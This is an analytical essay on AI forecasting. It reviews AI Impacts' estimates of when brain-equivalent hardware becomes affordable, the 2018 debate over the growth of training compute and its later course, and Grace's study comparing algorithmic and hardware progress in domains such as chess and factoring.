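Grace started from a price of $10<sup>-13</sup> for one FLOPS sustained for an hour, which is roughly $3 per GFLOPS spread over three years. Multiplying this by an estimate of the brain's FLOPS gives the hourly cost of hardware that matches the brain. She then assumed that this cost would fall tenfold every four years and asked when it would reach $100 an hour.

Moravec's estimate was in MIPS, so Grace converted it to FLOPS using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found among real computers, in which a machine's speed in millions of FLOPS is about 2.3 × MIPS<sup>0.89</sup>. Moravec's 100 million MIPS then becomes 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPS.

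| Brain estimate | FLOPS | Hourly cost in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 | Hourly cost in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | $3 | about 2009 | 1 cent |
| Kurzweil | 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 | about 2019 | $4 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10<sup>18</sup> | $100,000 | 2027 | $430 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | $1 billion | 2043 | $4.3 million |
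| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | $1 trillion | 2055 | $4.3 billion |

The last column applies Grace's method to the average AI chip sold in the final quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on these chips bought about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second, or 8.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS with 16-bit numbers.

The nearer dates held up well. In 2016, NVIDIA's P100 chips would have supplied Kurzweil's 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS for about $160 an hour, so around 2019 was a good guess for when the price would fall to $100. If computing per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the cost of running the spiking network will fall to $100 an hour in about 2029, two years later than Grace calculated.

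This was partly luck. AI Impacts later estimated that the 2015 starting price was 10 to 100 times too high and that the assumed fall in price was too fast. The two errors partly cancelled over a decade, but they cancel less over longer periods. At 49% a year, the electrophysiology date moves from 2043 to about 2053, and the metabolome date from 2055 to about 2070.

Sandberg and Bostrom had also forecast when a $1 million project could buy enough hardware for each of the same three levels of detail. They got 2019 to 2044 by extrapolating from supercomputers and 2042 to 2087 by extrapolating from ordinary computers. Grace's range, 2027 to 2055, starts and ends later than the first of these and earlier than the second.

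### Why $100 an hour

Moravec had used a much lower price. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, because the owner of a machine worth tens of millions of dollars would use it for scientific problems that nothing else could solve rather than for work that any person could do.

Grace did not understand this position well, but she thought $1,000 was far too low. A $1,000 brain that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. Her own threshold of $1 million is roughly what a machine should be worth if it lasts three years and replaces a person paid $50 an hour.

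The exact wage matters much less than the choice between $1,000 and $1 million. Using $50 an hour instead of $100 delays the date by about a year if computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, and by about five years if that takes 16 years.

The threshold also assumes that the hardware does useful work around the clock. If it had useful work for only 40 hours a week, as in Grace's reply to Moravec, it would have to cost about a quarter as much to compete with a worker paid $100 an hour.

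### The 2017 calculation

The December 2017 page from AI Impacts put numbers into its waiting-time formula, T = log<sub>R</sub>(H/C).

To get H, the price-performance that matches a worker, AI Impacts started from its TEPS-based estimate of 1 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 34 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS for the brain. Three years of work at $100 an hour, around the clock, comes to about $2.6 million, so that is what a buyer could pay for the hardware:

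10<sup>16</sup> / 2.6 million ≈ 0.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS per dollar

34 × 10<sup>16</sup> / 2.6 million ≈ 13 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS per dollar

C is the price-performance of hardware in 2017, which the project put at 0.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 30 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOPS per dollar. R is the factor by which price-performance grows each year, from 1.16 (tenfold in about 16 years) to 1.78 (tenfold in 4 years).

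The earliest date combines the lowest brain estimate with the cheapest hardware, and the latest date combines the highest brain estimate with the most expensive hardware:

log<sub>1.16</sub>(0.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> / 30 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ −14 years

log<sub>1.16</sub>(13 × 10<sup>10</sup> / 0.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 41 years

Counting from the end of 2017, this runs from about 2004 to 2059. A negative number means that hardware had already passed the threshold.

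The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each. This gave a range of −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of brain estimates. The estimated chance that human-level hardware had already arrived was around 20% to 40%.

AI Impacts gave the narrower brain estimates 60% of the weight and the broader ones 40%. If one set implied a 20% chance that hardware already matched a human worker and the other implied 40%, the weighted average would be 28% or 32%, depending on which set gave the higher chance. AI Impacts settled on a 30% chance that hardware had already reached that point, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would take longer. Most of the 25% probably comes from the broader estimates, since the narrower range ends around 2040. If the 45% is spread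 evenly over the years to 2040, the total chance reaches 50% in about 2027. AI Impacts said it was not confident in any of these figures.

### What made the range so wide

Uncertainty about the price of computers (C) widened the range more than uncertainty about the brain (H). C varies by a factor of 100, which at the slow growth rate accounts for 31 of the 55 years. H varies by a factor of about 32, which accounts for the other 24.

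The project should have been able to narrow the range for C, since 2017 chip prices were public. But its price survey had kept the unexplained 2015 figure of $3 per GFLOPS as an upper limit. With only the newer GPU prices, the latest date would have been about 25 years away instead of 41. The low end of the price range was also doubtful, because it used theoretical peak speeds, which AI Impacts thought could be up to ten times too high.

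AI Impacts listed two growth rates but used only the slower one to calculate both ends of its range. This gives the wider range, because slower growth puts a past crossing further back and a future one further ahead. At the faster rate, the same H and C give −3.5 to 10.5 years, or mid-2014 to mid-2028. Epoch AI later measured a tenfold gain every 8.2 years for GPUs, and that rate gives −7 to 22 years.

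The early end of the range, 2004, is wrong. The formula gives that date only if prices had fallen slowly for the previous 14 years, but the project's 2015 review had found much faster falls for most of that period. Ponce's chart of Epoch AI's data shows that the best-value GPU of 2008 offered about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOPS per dollar. That is an eighth of the lowest value of H, so hardware could not have passed even that value by 2004.

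A more serious problem is that H and C describe different kinds of machine. AI Impacts converted the brain's TEPS into FLOPS using the ratio it had found in supercomputers, which have fast networks between their processors. It then priced those FLOPS mostly as if they came from separate graphics cards, which lack such a network. A supercomputer cost about $3 per GFLOPS in 2017. At that price, T is 17 to 41 years at the slow growth rate, and no part of the range has passed. The 30% chance that human-level hardware had already arrived therefore depended heavily on graphics card prices.

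### How much of the range hardware has passed

Current chips have passed most of the range from 0.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> to 13 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS per dollar. The table uses Epoch AI's 2025 prices and shows how much of the range they have passed on a logarithmic scale, because the formula works in multiples.

| Hardware | FLOPS per dollar (16-bit) | Share of the range passed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 3.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 65% |
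| NVIDIA GB200 | 6.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 81% |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | 8.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 89% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 17 × 10<sup>10</sup> | all |
| Google TPU v6e | 22 × 10<sup>10</sup> | all |

At 49% growth a year, the average chip would reach the top of the range around the end of 2026. With the same growth rate, and the H100 and the TPU as the two ends of C, the formula gives a T between −10 and 3 years, counted from late 2025.

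These figures are somewhat high. Dividing Epoch AI's bit-based scores by 16 overstates the 16-bit speed of chips that score best with shorter numbers, and the Amazon and Google prices include only what those companies pay to have the chips made. All the speeds are also theoretical peaks. An H100 running at 20% to 70% of its peak would offer 0.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> to 2.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS per dollar, which is still above the bottom of the range.

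The 2017 figure for C was based on 32-bit arithmetic and the hardware's purchase price. Our World in Data tracks the same quantity, adjusted for inflation, and Ponce's chart of it gives just over 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> for the best-value GPU of 2022, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX. This figure is nearly three-quarters of the way through the range, so most of the progress doesn't depend on switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

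The comparison is less favourable at rental prices. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, lists H100s at $5.97 an hour from Amazon and $1.49 from the cheapest provider. For $100 an hour, a customer could rent about 17 to 67 of them, with a combined peak of 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 6.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS. This is above AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain but well below the high one. Renting enough H100s to match the high estimate would cost about $500 to $2,000 an hour.

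Rents have also been rising. Sarı reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These are not exact price changes, because the mix of chips on offer changes from month to month. Still, renters may not benefit from falling prices as soon as the formula implies.

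Changing the brain estimate affects the answer more than changing the chip. Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS requires 0.04 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS per dollar, which the best GPU of 2008 already offered. Sandberg and Bostrom's 10<sup>18</sup> requires 38 × 10<sup>10</sup>, more than any chip in the table offers. In TEPS, the unit that H came from, hardware matching even the low estimate still cost several times $100 an hour in 2025.

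### What the dates implied

In 2015, Grace described the possible dates as spanning half a century, a period that had already begun. By 2017, AI Impacts judged that the most likely period for human-level hardware to arrive was well under way. If hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should already exist or arrive within several decades. If hardware passed the human level without a notable change in AI, that would be evidence against hardware mattering most.

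Moravec's estimate shows how hard it is to apply this test. Grace remarked that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if hardware were far more important than software and his estimate, her conversion and her prices were all correct. There was no robot revolution in 2015, so at least one of these four assumptions was wrong, but we can't tell which from that alone. For example, it could mean that hardware matters less than assumed or that Moravec's estimate for the brain was too low, depending on which assumption a reader trusts more.

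In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to estimate what AI agents cost for work that takes a software engineer an hour, at a cost of about $120. The agents cost from 40 cents to $40 at their most economical, but much more on the longest tasks they could manage, where they succeed only half the time. For each hour of an engineer's work, GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones, and another OpenAI model, o3, reached $350.

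Ord warned that the OpenAI prices might be several times too high. His method probably also overstates the cost of the longest tasks, because it divides a budget large enough for a model's longest successes by the length of a more typical task. AI could do some software work for far less than a person would cost well before it could do everything a person can. A forecast based on when a whole brain's worth of hardware will cost no more than a worker's wage doesn't account for this.

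The first useful system might also be much larger than one worker. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) describes a machine that costs a thousand times as much as a person and does a thousand times as much work. If performance rises faster than the amount of hardware, such a machine could compete with people before a machine that does one person's work could. AI Impacts had not investigated whether performance rises that fast.

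### Running a mind and training one

The main flaw in both calculations is that they leave out the cost of training a mind and count only the cost of running it. A neural network must be trained before it can do anything useful, and training takes far more computation than an hour of work afterwards. H compares only the hourly cost of hardware with an hourly wage, so even a perfect estimate of T gives only the date when a trained mind would be affordable to run.

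*On AI and Compute* describes a milestone that Ryan Carey proposed, which is enough computing to run a human brain for 18 years. An AI given that much might match an 18-year-old if its algorithms worked as well as a brain's. At $100 an hour, the 18 years would cost about $16 million. Finishing in three months would take 72 times the hardware needed to run one brain, and a hundred attempts would cost $1.6 billion.

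Grace's 2015 threshold for building the first system was $1 million. A single 18-year run fits that budget only when hardware is 16 times cheaper than human-level hardware, which adds about 5 years to the date if prices fall tenfold every four years, and 19 if they fall tenfold every 16. A developer willing to spend $16 million wouldn't face this extra delay, provided the first attempt worked.

Running cost is the right measure for working out how many minds the world could run once it had a working one. Developers pay for training once and can then make copies. Running 10,000 copies for three years at $100 an hour each would cost about $26 billion, far more than a hundred training runs. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) estimated that all the world's computers could run a few hundred minds. She put the world's hardware at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS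 or more and used a median brain estimate of 10<sup>18</sup>. By Epoch AI's figures, the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 alone could run about 5,300 minds.

Neither of the pages that dated human-level hardware, the 2015 post and the 2017 calculation, mentions training, and the 2017 page still had no term for it when AI Impacts last updated it in May 2020. Grace's earlier critique of hardware forecasts discussed the trade-off between hardware and software and the choice of price, but not the computing used in training. The project's research agenda came closest, listing bigger and better training sets among the causes of progress, but it did not address the cost of processing them.

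The project did publish on training costs soon afterwards, in a 2018 AI Impacts post containing Carey's proposal. Later writers sometimes made the distinction explicit. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) assumes that somebody already knows how to build a human-level system and has spent a few years making it efficient, then addresses how much hardware it needs to run.

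## How much would be spent on training

The computation used in the largest AI training runs grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017, far faster than the price of computing fell. AI Impacts published two guest posts about this in 2018. Ryan Carey calculated when a single run would become too expensive even for the US government, and Ben Garfinkel argued that the growth was a reason to expect less from AI. The growth stalled almost immediately afterwards, when the largest runs still cost around $10 million, and later resumed at about fivefold a year.

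### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's May 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that GPUs ran at a third of their peak. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the second method gives

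2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

and the first gives 0.0054. AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017, used about 300,000 times as much. Training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

OpenAI attributed part of this growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The company expected cost to limit the trend eventually, though perhaps not for several years. It also listed important results that had needed little computation, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model in that paper used about a 20,000th as much computation as AlphaGo Zero.

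### When the money would run out

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to continue. His calculation has four inputs:

- The largest run grows tenfold every 0.97 years, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.5 months.
- The price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, a range he took from AI Impacts' price studies. The cost of the largest run therefore rises tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years.
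- AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run.
- The US government might spend up to 1% of GDP on one run, or $200 billion, as it had on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The ceiling is 20,000 times the starting cost, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, so the waiting time is

4.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.9 years

4.3 × 1.39 ≈ 6.0 years

A $200 billion training run would arrive between mid-2023 and mid-2024, counting from July 2018. Carey set the limit for a private company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. A run would reach that limit between spring 2022 and early 2023. Specialized hardware that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so he put the end of the trend 3.5 to 10 years away.

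Carey's calculation contains a small error. The yearly growth in cost is the yearly growth in compute minus the yearly fall in prices, all in orders of magnitude. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, but Carey used 0.97 as the yearly growth. With the correct figure, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and a training run reaches $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years, four to six months sooner than Carey estimated.

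The starting cost is less certain. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware used to train AlphaGo Zero cost as much as $35 million, but other projects also used that hardware. Renting the computing power from Google would also have cost about $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of its public price. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, and a single run takes up only part of the hardware's working life.

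The ceiling is doubtful as well. According to the source Carey quoted, the Manhattan Project's entire three-year cost was nearly 1% of 1945 GDP, or about a third of that per year on average. But neither problem changes the date much. Because costs rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date by only that long.

### A childhood's worth of computing

Carey then asked which milestones the largest runs would pass before the money ran out. The main one was his childhood milestone, enough computing to run a human brain for 18 years. To match an 18-year-old, an AI trained with that much computing would need to learn as efficiently as a brain and have similar data and built-in knowledge.

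The amount depends on how much computing the brain does. The table shows the results of his method for the estimates he used and for Carlsmith's later one.

| Brain estimate | FLOPS | 18 years, in petaflop/s-days | 18 years, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 200 | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Carlsmith | 10<sup>15</sup> | 6,600 | 5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Median of AI Impacts' collection | 10<sup>18</sup> | 6.6 million | 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
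| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 5.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, already more than the figure in the first row. If the trend of the time continued, the largest run would pass the median within 3.5 years, by the start of 2022, but the metabolome figure was out of reach.

Carey also derived the median figure by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 1.2 million FLOPS each, the computation needed to run a standard model of a neuron's voltage. But that product is 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, about an eighth of 10<sup>18</sup>. Using it would lower the milestone to about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

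An AI might need far more experience than a child. AlphaGo Zero played 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which at an hour a game is nearly 300 years of play. The trend would take another 14 months to reach the computing needed to simulate a brain for that long. Carey thought general intelligence might need even more examples than Go does. On the other hand, the original AlphaGo, which began by studying human games, needed about a tenth as many examples as AlphaGo Zero. Simulating a brain may also take much more computing than the brain's thinking requires.

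He also considered repeating evolution. Simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons for a billion years would take at least 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> petaflop/s-days, which he expected to remain out of reach for decades. He doubted anyone would need to do this, since human designers would probably supply most of the learning method.

### Whether faster growth meant an earlier date

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the compute trend to argue that human-level AI might be near. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel objected that the same data could support the opposite view. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if computing had grown faster than they thought, each increase in computing must have produced less improvement than they thought.

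For example, suppose a test score rose 34 points in five years. Someone who believed that compute doubled every two years would attribute about 14 points to each doubling. If compute doubled every 3.5 months, there were about 17 doublings, and each added about 2 points. Such fast growth is also harder to sustain, as Garfinkel noted, citing Carey. He concluded that progress should slow fairly soon and that AI would by then be less advanced than people hoped.

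He pointed out that people usually see such trends in other fields as a bad sign. Drug companies, for instance, worry that they spend more and more on research without finding new drugs any faster.

Garfinkel accepted that the optimistic reading could be right if there is a threshold of computing for human-level AI. Faster growth might then mean reaching it in five years instead of ten. To make this case, one would have to estimate the threshold from other evidence, show that enough computing to reach it will be available before growth stops, and argue that this computing is nearly all that human-level AI requires. He thought it very hard to make all three steps convincing. *On AI and Compute*, a reply to both posts, accepts his reading as the default but raises the possibility that AI systems will have more computing than the brain by the time the trend ends.

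His argument about past returns is sound, but future computing can bring different returns if people use it for something else. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used less than twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, yet it could write about almost any subject, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Progress also did not slow as he expected. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI ability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year.

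### What happened to the growth

The trend ended well before developers would have run out of money to continue it. According to *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million to $12 million. A run large enough to stay on the trend would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion, which Google or Amazon could have paid, but probably no developer yet expected such a run to be worth its cost. Carey had allowed for this by calling his figures upper bounds and noting that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful economically.

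Growth then resumed more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models of all kinds. OpenAI's trend was nearly elevenfold a year, which over five years would have made training runs about 140,000 times larger, compared with about 3,000 times at fivefold growth.

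Carey was right that spending drove the growth. Computing per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year, so spending must supply the rest of the fivefold growth:

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

This is close to the 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives a slower rise of about threefold a year from 2009 to 2022. Carey's method had implied a rise of five- to eightfold a year.

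Carey's dates were much too early. In June 2022, when a $20 billion run should have been close by those dates, the most expensive supercomputer had cost $200 million, according to Epoch AI. By June 2025 the most expensive was xAI's Colossus, with over $7 billion of hardware. Its successor, Colossus 2, had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026, and Epoch AI expects that to reach $58 billion in early 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects a $200 billion machine for 2030, at least six years after Carey's date for a run of that price.

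A training run also costs much less than the machine it uses. If Colossus 2 lasts five years, using all of it for three months costs about $1.8 billion, excluding electricity and staff.

### How large the runs of 2026 were

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026). That figure is about 620 times AlphaGo Zero's total, and the 2018 trend would have reached it by early 2021.

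If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 20% to 70% of its peak speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $80 million to $280 million. This estimate excludes preliminary experiments, which Carey included in his $10 million figure. Even so, a final run of this size costs far less than the $20 billion he thought a company might spend.

The statement covers most, but not all, Claude models. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the figure, and guesses that the company's next large run will use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. By the same method, that run would cost $1.2 billion to $4.2 billion.

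Kaplan added that many of the models had used considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The measured growth rates rely on outsiders' estimates of the size of most recent runs. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir_Nesov lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for one group of Claude models. If others have also overestimated the newest runs, actual growth since 2020 has been slower than fivefold a year.

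Carey's median estimate for a childhood was 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and he expected the largest training run to pass that by 2022. Most of these Claude models used less than a fifth of it. With Carlsmith's brain estimate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would equal about 175 childhoods. The milestone is therefore little help in predicting when AI will match an adult unless one already knows both how much computing the brain does and how efficiently the AI learns. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the small runs to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

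### What companies could afford

Carey underestimated what private companies would spend on computing as a whole. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These sums pay for experiments and for running models for customers as well as for training.

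The largest cloud companies were on course to make nearly $700 billion of capital investments in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). That is about 3.5 times what Carey thought the US government could spend on one training run, but the money pays for many data centres and some of it is for future years.

The industry as a whole may now be closer to the kind of budget limit he described than any single training run is. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then need savings, loans or investors to increase spending further. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, judged from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

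### Why the price studies missed this

In its 2015 and 2017 calculations, AI Impacts held the buyer's budget fixed. A dollar bought about 37 times as much AI computing in 2025 as in 2016, but Anthropic's yearly spending on computing rose about 90-fold in only three years.

Until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with the improvement in chips, so a forecaster could ignore spending and look only at hardware prices with little error. The faster growth after 2012 was visible in published papers well before 2018, but nobody at AI Impacts had added up the operations used in the training runs they described.

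Leaving out growth in spending makes a large difference to a forecast. If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year and budgets stay fixed, developers need about 17 years to afford a training run 1,000 times larger. If budgets also grow, so that training compute rises fivefold a year, they need a little over four years.

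## Better methods against faster machines in six domains

Cheaper chips and bigger budgets give AI developers more computing, while better methods let them get the same result with less. AI Impacts' main evidence on how fast methods improve came from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report that Grace wrote for MIRI the year before the project began. Grace (2013) concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

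Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so orders of magnitude are the best way to compare them. If computers become 100 times faster and algorithms improve by half as many orders of magnitude, the algorithmic gain is tenfold, and new programs on new computers run 1,000 times faster. A forecaster who expects computing to get ten times cheaper every 12 years should expect a tenfold total gain every 6 to 8 years if AI software improves as fast as the software Grace studied.

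### How to tell the two apart

Researchers can measure software progress by running old and new programs on the same computer, and hardware progress by running the same program on old and new computers. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured the hardware gain with part of a commercial planning program that had hardly changed in 20 years. On 16 problems, the average time fell from 1,146 seconds on a Pentium III to 56 seconds on a modern Intel i7, about a 20-fold speedup. The gain was only half as large when other programs kept the i7 busy.

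Often nobody had run either test, so Grace started from the total progress and subtracted what faster hardware would have contributed on its own. This requires estimating how much a faster computer helps, which varies by task.

### The evidence from each domain

| Domain | Progress | Part due to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 19% less time a year on industrial and handcrafted problems | Little or none, since the machines were similar |
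| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half, very uncertain |
| Go | One rank a year | About half |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubled every year | None, since the machine was the same |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace compared the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests between programs that solve such problems. The organisers used the same machines in the first two and somewhat newer ones in the third. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests, the best time fell by an average of 19% a year. The report's summary gives 5% to 15%, which is lower than most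 of its detailed results.

A 19% cut in time makes a solver about 23% faster. By Coyle and Hampton's measure, ordinary processors also became about 23% faster each year after 2000, so software and hardware contributed about equally. But AI Impacts' 2015 review put growth in computing per dollar at 78% a year, and the solvers' gain is only about a third of that. The ratio of software to hardware progress therefore depends on how one measures hardware.

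Go programs gained about one rank a year for three decades. A rank is worth one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. Doubling a program's computing power added around 100 points of Elo, a measure of playing strength, at mid-range skill levels and less at higher ones. If a rank is worth about 100 Elo points and hardware performance doubles every two years, better hardware accounts for half a rank a year, or half the progress.

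For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report that argued for more funding of large simulations. In its chart for fusion energy, better methods had contributed about as much as better hardware. According to the same report, faster computers improved simulations of magnetic materials by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms added another seven. The contribution from algorithms is far above Grace's range, but impressive examples would have helped the report's case for funding.

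Machine learning provided the least useful evidence, although it was the domain closest to AI. The accuracy of programs that work out the grammar of sentences, for example, rose from about 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to 93% by 2008. The tests were not directly comparable. Percentages can also understate progress, since going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors. Grace did not divide these gains between hardware and software, so the gains could not support the 50% to 100% figure.

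### Factoring

Factoring a large number means finding smaller numbers that multiply to give it. Much internet security depends on this being hard. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017) revised Grace's data and found that the largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in 1970 to 232 digits in 2009. The record grew by an average of about 4.5 digits a year from 1970 to 2017, and by about 6 a year between 1988 and 2009.

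The computation used to set each record grew about 10,000-fold between 1990 and 2010. AI Impacts could not say how much of the progress this explained, because it had not worked out how the computation needed should grow with the number of digits, which it listed as a topic for further research.

A rough answer is possible. The 116-digit record of 1990 used a method called the quadratic sieve. According to the standard formula, its running time for a number n grows roughly as

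e<sup>√(ln n × ln ln n)</sup>

For a 232-digit number this is about 240 million times as large as for a 116-digit one. Factoring the 232-digit number took only about 10,000 times as much computation as the 1990 record, so better methods must have cut the computation needed by a factor of about 24,000. By this estimate, algorithms contributed about as much as the extra computation did. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

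The saving also depends on the size of the number. The later records used the number field sieve, which has little or no advantage over the quadratic sieve at around 116 digits but a huge one at 232. Someone who looked only at numbers that people could already factor in 1990 would have found much less progress.

### Chess worked through

Elo ratings predict how well one player will score against another. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 200 points above about 76%. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and the rating of its leading program rose by about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007.

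To find hardware's share, one first needs to know how many points a faster computer adds. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of the program Belle against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra level added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger ones. Searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings:

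200 / log<sub>2</sub>(6) ≈ 77 points per doubling

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was that doubling a processor's speed added 60 points. In 2008 the Swedish association moved to computers with twice the speed, four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. Grace estimated that the extra cores and the new operating system accounted for most of the rise, leaving 0 to 30 points for the doubled speed.

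The other input is how often hardware performance doubled. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, the amount a dollar buys doubles every 1.2 years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), by the forum user hippke, gives the speeds of one program, Stockfish 8, on home computers of different ages. Stockfish examined about 6,200 positions a second on a Pentium from 1995 and 71 million on an AMD processor from 2021, which is a doubling every 1.9 years.

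Multiplying the two inputs gives the points that hardware adds each year. The percentages are shares of the 50-point total.

| Points per doubling | Hardware doubles every 1.2 years | Hardware doubles every 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 (50%) | 16 (31%) |
| 60 | 50 (100%) | 31 (62%) |
| 77 | 64 (129%) | 40 (80%) |

Hardware could therefore explain anything from a third of the progress to all of it. Grace called the estimates very noisy but consistent with about half. The highest figures are unlikely to be right because software also improved. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was rated 210 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

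### Old chess programs on new computers

Direct tests avoid some of this arithmetic. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first played Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern version of Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match could not measure how much stronger it was.

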